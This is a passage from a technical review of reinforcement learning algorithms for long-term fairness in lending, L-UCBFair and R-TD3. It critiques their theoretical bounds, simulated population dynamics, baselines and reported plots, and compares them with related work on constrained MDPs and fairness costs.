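Worst-case bounds are often very pessimistic, and a better proof could lower this one, but only to a limited extent. Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, reached the best possible rate for unconstrained linear MDPs, up to logarithmic factors, after other researchers found an error in their first version and helped repair it. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, give that rate as d√(H³K). This rate falls below HK once K exceeds d²H, which is still about 410,000 episodes here. A useful guarantee for a real lender would need stronger assumptions about how people respond, which the paper was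 intended to avoid.

### What the totals leave out

Distortion adds up the shortfalls across episodes before setting any negative total to zero, so a surplus in one episode cancels a shortfall in another. With H = 150 and a requirement of 144 per episode, a bank can score 138 in one episode and 150 in the next and have zero distortion over the two.

Later algorithms avoid this. Yu and colleagues bound the sum of the shortfalls alone, at the same leading order. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) meets the constraint in every episode with high probability. It is optimistic about reward but pessimistic about the constraint, so in lending it would score untried decisions as unfair. When no plan meets the constraint under these pessimistic estimates, it uses a policy already known to be safe. Approving everyone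 would satisfy demographic parity, at great expense, but a bank aiming for qualification-rate parity may not know of a safe policy. The algorithm's regret bound is also much larger, about 64,000 times that of L-UCBFair when H = 100, d = 64 and the safety margin is 10.

The definitions let each episode start from any population. This matters because a society can't be reset, so each episode starts with the population left by the previous one. But the definitions also don't count damage that carries over into later episodes. If exploration lowers a group's qualification rate from 60% to 40% in the first episode, the benchmark policy also starts the second episode from 40%, so the lost 20 points add nothing to later regret.

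The proof also seems narrower than the definitions. It separates distortion from regret by replacing the K plans with a single policy that has the same average results, but this step is written for one fixed starting state. Yu and colleagues and Kitamura and colleagues explicitly assume a fixed starting state. As written, the distortion bound needs a further argument before it applies to a population that carries over from one episode to the next.

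The algorithm doesn't count benefits that arrive after step H, so in the last month of each episode the bank's estimates include only immediate results. Longer episodes make this less important, but for a fixed total number of months the bound grows as H^1.5, so episodes four times as long make it eight times larger. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) avoids the cutoff by using average reward over an unlimited run. It assumes, roughly, that the decision-maker can eventually move the system between any two of its lasting states. This assumption fails if a group can fall to a level from which no lending policy can raise it.

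### First, and as tight as any?

Yin and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, L-UCBFair is the first model-free algorithm with such guarantees for continuous states and actions that does not need a simulator. The algorithms of Yu and colleagues and Kitamura and colleagues are consistent with this claim, since both use finite lists of actions. The advance is still modest, because L-UCBFair itself reduces the actions to a finite list of regions. The same method would probably work for the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, whose bound depends only logarithmically on the number of actions.

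They also say that their bounds are as tight as any for discrete actions. The order of the regret bound still matches that of Yu and colleagues, who don't assume Slater's condition and let rewards and constraints change arbitrarily between episodes. But their learner observes the full reward and constraint functions after each episode, while L-UCBFair observes only the results of its own decisions. Wei, Liu and Ying proved a much smaller bound on violations, H√(dK), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023), within months of the L-UCBFair paper's final version. Their bound is for constraints that apply at every step, so it isn't a direct replacement.

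### Learning on real people

The theorem assumes the features are known, but Yin and colleagues had to learn them. They collected 100,000 samples under a random policy and trained the network on them before running L-UCBFair. This fits badly with the premise that the bank has no simulator. At one decision a month, collecting the samples would take over 8,000 years. A bank could use old records instead, but past lenders did not choose their cutoffs at random. They also trained the network to predict only current reward and fairness. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot capture linear transitions, and that their assumption is stronger than the theorem's.

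*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns its features during deployment. Its bounds grow as K^(3/4) instead of √K, and they also grow with the number of actions, so they don't help with continuous cutoffs. For every episode that counts towards regret and violation, the algorithm runs 2H more that don't. With H = 100, 200 of every 201 episodes don't count, although in lending all of them would affect people.

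Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, object to learning long-term fairness through repeated deployment. Data on re-offending typically cover two years, university students take three to six years to graduate, and loans can run for 30 years, so the learner would wait years for each update. People with identical features may get different decisions before and after an update, which can undermine trust. Applicants also bear harm now for the sake of later fairness. L-UCBFair updates its plan only between episodes, so the plan changes less often, but a bad plan stays in force longer.

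They instead estimate from historical data how people's features change after each decision, and then choose one fixed policy. If μ is the target distribution of credit scores in a group and P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under policy π, they require μ = μP_π, so that a population that reaches the target stays there. They also require that people can eventually move from any score to any other and that the scores do not cycle with a fixed period, which ensures that the population gets to the target from any starting point. A regulator could examine the whole predicted path before the bank lends to anyone and add subsidies to protect people along the way.

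This seems the better approach where good records exist. But if earlier lenders always refused people with low scores, the records contain no evidence of how a loan would have affected them, so someone has to make those loans before anyone can estimate the effect. The model, like the loan example of Wen and colleagues, leaves out the influence of peers. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* also describes reinforcement learning as flexible but data-intensive and often unsuitable for real-world use, and calls for more efficient ways to estimate the dynamics.

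## What the simulated populations showed

Yin and colleagues tested L-UCBFair and R-TD3 on simulated populations, where they set the rule for how the population responds and the algorithms had to learn it. Each population has two groups of fixed size. The state is the two groups' qualification rates, and the bank's action is to set a score cutoff for each group. An episode lasts 100 steps on synthetic data and 150 on data fitted to real records.

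In the synthetic version, scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified people. The other version uses the Adult data set, a collection of US census records from the University of California, Irvine. Its groups are women and men, and "qualified" means earning more than $50,000 a year. At every step the simulation reweights the records to match the current qualification rates, then fits a logistic regression that predicts income from the other features and uses the predicted probability as the person's score. The link between features and income therefore comes from real data, but the way people respond to decisions is invented in both versions.

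### How the simulated people respond

People copy successful members of their own group, as in Raab and Yang Liu's 2021 model. If q(t) is a group's qualification rate, W₁ the average payoff to its qualified members and W₀ the average payoff to its unqualified members, the replicator equation is

q(t+1) = q(t)·W₁/W̄, where W̄ = q(t)·W₁ + (1 − q(t))·W₀.

The payoffs depend on the bank's decisions. Suppose an accepted person gets 4 if qualified and 5 if unqualified, and a rejected person gets 2 if qualified and 1 if unqualified. Half of a group is qualified, and the bank accepts 80% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified. Then the average payoff is W₁ = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 for the qualified and W₀ = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 for the unqualified. The average for the whole group, W̄, is 2.9, so the qualification rate rises to 0.5 × 3.6/2.9 = 62%. If the bank instead accepts 95% of the qualified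 and 90% of the unqualified, W₁ is 3.9 and W₀ is 4.6, and the rate falls to 46%.

These numbers are invented, but they follow the paper's conditions. Everyone prefers acceptance, accepted people do better without the cost of becoming qualified, and neither label is better under both of the bank's possible decisions. Rejected people must therefore do better if they are qualified, so a bank can raise the qualification rate by rejecting everybody. If qualification took effort and was worth nothing without a loan, rejecting everybody would lower the rate.

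The rule resembles the "lack of motivation" effect in the 2020 model, since easy acceptance leads to lower qualification. The paper reports no experiments with the opposite, "leg-up" response, so the algorithms, which were not given the dynamics in advance, had to learn only one broad kind.

### The competing policies

The Myopic baseline picks the cutoffs with the lowest immediate loss. It searches by gradient descent, which starts from a pair of cutoffs and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the loss. The Maxmin baseline does the same for the loss of whichever group is worse off. Each also has a "Fair" version, which minimizes (1 − λ) times the loss plus λ times the disparity, with λ = ½ in the reported figures.

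The fairness criterion is demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds or qualification-rate parity. Disparity is half the squared gap between the groups in the rate that the criterion compares. Equalized odds compares two rates, so its disparity is half the sum of the two squared gaps.

R-TD3 adapts TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning method. One neural network chooses the cutoffs while two others estimate the future total, and TD3 uses the less favourable estimate to guard against overconfidence. Yin and colleagues train it to minimize

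Σ [(1 − τ/H)·L + (τ/H)·D]

over the steps τ = 1 to H. In a 150-step episode, fairness has 10% of the weight at step 15 and 90% at step 135. The same disparity costs 150 times as much at the last step as at the first. The idea is to let the bank be unfair early if this leads to a better population later. But this is a different problem from the one that L-UCBFair addresses, where the total disparity has a limit and its timing doesn't matter. People who need a loan early in the episode get little protection from R-TD3's objective.

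### When only good approvals count

In one set of tasks, the reward is the true-positive share, the fraction of the population that is both qualified and approved. On synthetic data, the fair baselines drove both groups towards low qualification under demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. L-UCBFair and R-TD3 drove both groups towards high qualification and so achieved a higher true-positive share. In their June 2023 preprint, Yin and colleagues report that under demographic parity the greedy baseline led to a population in which nobody was qualified, while L-UCBFair led to one in which everybody was.

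L-UCBFair gave up some immediate reward to achieve this. The authors plot how much it gave up, compared with a greedy agent that ignores fairness, on a scale that ends at 0.1, or a tenth of the population.

With the invented payoffs, a bank can earn more in total by taking a lower reward at first. In a group where half the people are qualified, a bank that accepts everyone gets a reward of 0.50 in the first month, while one that accepts 80% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified gets 0.40. The share of qualified people then falls in the first bank's population and rises in the second's. In the second month the lenient bank gets 0.44 and the selective bank gets 0.50, and by the end of the third the selective bank is ahead in total, by 1.48 to 1.33. After ten updates, 10% of the lenient bank's population is qualified, compared with 99% of the selective bank's.

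This comparison is too easy for the learners, though. The reward counts true positives but has no penalty for false positives, so a loan that defaults costs the bank nothing. The best myopic policy is therefore to approve everybody, if the permitted cutoffs go low enough. An ordinary lender would not do this, because defaults cost it money. Approving everybody also satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, so adding a fairness term does not change the baseline's best policy. Since the simulated people become less qualified when approval is easy, the baseline is bound to do badly in the long run.

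The result also depends on the direction of the response. With the leg-up probabilities from the 2020 example, approving everyone would bring the qualification rate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, the highest level any policy could sustain. The myopic policy would then also be the best in the long run, and a learner could at most match it.

On the Adult data, the baselines produced unequal qualification rates and earned less over an episode than the learners did from the same 16 starting populations. The Myopic-Fair policy increasingly violated demographic parity over time. Both learners again produced high qualification rates in both groups.

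But the baseline had a technical problem on the Adult data. A cutoff is the best immediate rule only if people with higher scores are always more likely to be qualified, which isn't true of the fitted scores. Yin and colleagues explain in the preprint that when the relation between score and qualification is irregular enough, gradient descent gets stuck near its random starting point, so the baseline's cutoff can look randomly chosen. Some of the learners' advantage may therefore come from the baseline's poor search rather than from their looking ahead. With only two cutoffs to set, Yin and colleagues could have tried 100 values of each and picked the best of the 10,000 pairs.

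### Equal qualification rates

The learners were also trained on synthetic data to equalize the groups' qualification rates, again with a reward for true positives. Both succeeded, and R-TD3 had the lower average loss. The baselines can't match them on this task because they look only one round ahead.

This supports the claim that reinforcement learning can handle a goal that only makes sense over many rounds. It is weaker evidence that the fairness term made the groups equal. Two groups with the same scores and payoffs will become equal if the bank makes everyone qualified, which the reward for true positives already favours.

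Yin and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the fairness term by comparing R-TD3 with plain TD3, which ignores fairness, on the Adult data. The fairness criterion was demographic parity, and correct rejections also earned a reward. Compared with TD3, R-TD3 reduced total disparity by moving the groups towards equal qualification, but had a higher total loss.

In the preprint, Yin and colleagues tested qualification-rate parity with a loss equal to the share of wrong decisions. Both algorithms reached parity, but only R-TD3 found the better equilibrium. L-UCBFair, the algorithm with the proof, therefore did worse than R-TD3 in both versions of this task.

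### When correct rejections count too

The remaining tasks add 0.8 times the true-negative share, the fraction of the population that is unqualified and rejected. This makes the myopic bank's decisions much more sensible. Approving someone who has probability p of being qualified earns p on average, and rejecting them earns 0.8(1 − p), so the bank approves people whose probability is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44%.

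Yin and colleagues report simulation results for R-TD3 but not for L-UCBFair. On synthetic data, the baselines moved the population to a line of possible equilibria well short of full qualification. R-TD3 generally got closer, but the authors note in the preprint that under equalized odds it took some starting populations to a worse equilibrium than the myopic policy did.

On the Adult data, R-TD3 had no clear advantage over the baselines. Yin and colleagues call this a "negative result" and say the possibility of such results is a risk for real deployments.

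One likely reason for the smaller benefit is that the new reward gives the bank less to gain from a better population. The bank can earn 1 by approving everyone when all are qualified, and 0.8 by rejecting everyone when nobody is. With the synthetic scores, it earns about 0.76 when half the population is qualified, because it makes mistakes. Under the true-positive reward, it earns nothing when nobody is qualified. The learners' clearest successes therefore came where the myopic policy was least realistic and the incentive to improve the population was strongest.

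### Reading the disparity plots

Shading in the paper's plots shows how unfair each policy is in each state, but the scales differ from plot to plot, so the shading isn't a reliable way to rank the methods. For demographic parity on synthetic data, the scale for Myopic-Fair ends at 0.001966 and the one for L-UCBFair ends at 1, so the same colour can mean very different gaps. One R-TD3 plot for demographic parity on the Adult data has a scale that ends at 0.8123. Half the squared gap between two approval rates can't exceed 0.5, so that plot may omit the factor of one half.

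L-UCBFair's training curves show averages. In the synthetic demographic-parity task, both its loss and its disparity fell over 2,000 iterations, as the authors point out, but the disparity axis runs only from 0.20 down to 0.12. A steady disparity of 0.12 corresponds to a gap of 49 percentage points between the groups' approval rates, or 35 points if the curve also omits the factor of one half. The Myopic-Fair scale, taken at face value, corresponds to a gap of at most 6 points. L-UCBFair apparently gave up much immediate fairness as well as immediate reward, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's statement that both policies violated demographic parity little or not at all.

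As Yin and colleagues emphasize, the theorem requires loss and disparity to fall. But regret measures the learner against the best policy that satisfies the constraint, and a falling curve can level off far from that policy. The plots also don't measure distortion against a stated requirement c̃. The preprint lists a multiplier of ν = 1 for L-UCBFair in these tasks. If Yin and colleagues kept it fixed, the experiments tested a constant penalty on unfairness rather than the theorem's adjustable one.

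### When a fairer policy pays

In these simulations, the bank benefits later from being more selective now, though it can also benefit from being more lenient. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (November 2026) considers a lender that uses past data to choose how much weight to give fairness, then meets the same applicants again after its decisions have changed their scores. The paper examines when a larger weight would have been at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them.

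Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so that on average it breaks even on an applicant with an 83% chance of repaying. If the applicant repays and that chance rises to 90%, the next loan earns an expected 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The first loan therefore brings an expected future gain of 0.83 × 0.4, or 0.33, which the lender would miss by refusing it. A fairness weight that makes the lender accept slightly more people from the disadvantaged group can therefore recover its cost through later loans.

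This holds when fairness means reducing the rejection rate of the worse-off group. If it means closing the gap between the groups, the lender may also reject more people from the other group, and the argument then works in reverse for them. In simulations with US credit scores, where repayment added 75 points, default subtracted 150 and rejection subtracted 50, every policy with a fairness weight below about 0.19 did worse than some fairer policy. At that weight, the cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580 and the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same. When the goal was to close the gap, the lender did best by ignoring fairness, because closing the gap raised the cutoff for white applicants, who made up 88% of the population.

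The lender's gain may also come from harm to borrowers. If its loss is the share of wrong decisions, an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying is the hardest to classify. Suppose the lender approves this person, who defaults and then has only a 20% chance of repaying next time. The lender can now reject the person and be wrong 20% of the time instead of 50%. In a simulation where scores could fall after a default but never rise, putting more weight on fairness improved the lender's accuracy while Black applicants became less qualified. This apparent benefit disappeared when the lender's loss was based on profit. The experiments of Yin and colleagues reward true negatives, which creates a similar danger, so anyone judging a policy by such a reward should also check qualification rates.

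The analysis covers only one round of responses and assumes known dynamics. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* also assumes known dynamics but covers many rounds. In a single round, making the groups' mean scores nearly equal can cost the lender almost all of its profit, even if the groups start out almost identical. Over a long period, the cost can become small if the lender invests in people whose scores it expects to rise, including some whose loans lose money at first. One proof makes the strong assumption that the people the lender selects hardly ever fail. In a simulation of a million people over 100 steps, which relaxed some of the proof's assumptions, an investment policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more than a myopic policy. The lender has to survive the early losses, and in the setting of Yin and colleagues it would also have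 to pay for learning which investments work.

### Testing the response on real people

Yin and colleagues say that truly validating their approach would require deploying it on actual populations, which they call "practically and ethically fraught". They add that a bank may struggle to justify lower utility or unfair decisions to the people affected, especially when its guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold.

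Researchers can test some of the assumptions about behaviour more easily. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) reports experiments in which people interact repeatedly with an AI model and can improve their qualifications between decisions, partly to check the assumptions of earlier models, including the 2020 one. Such experiments could show whether acceptance tends to encourage people or make them complacent, and so whether these simulations rank the payoffs correctly. They are less likely to establish the size of the effects, because being turned down in a study matters far less to a participant than being refused a mortgage.
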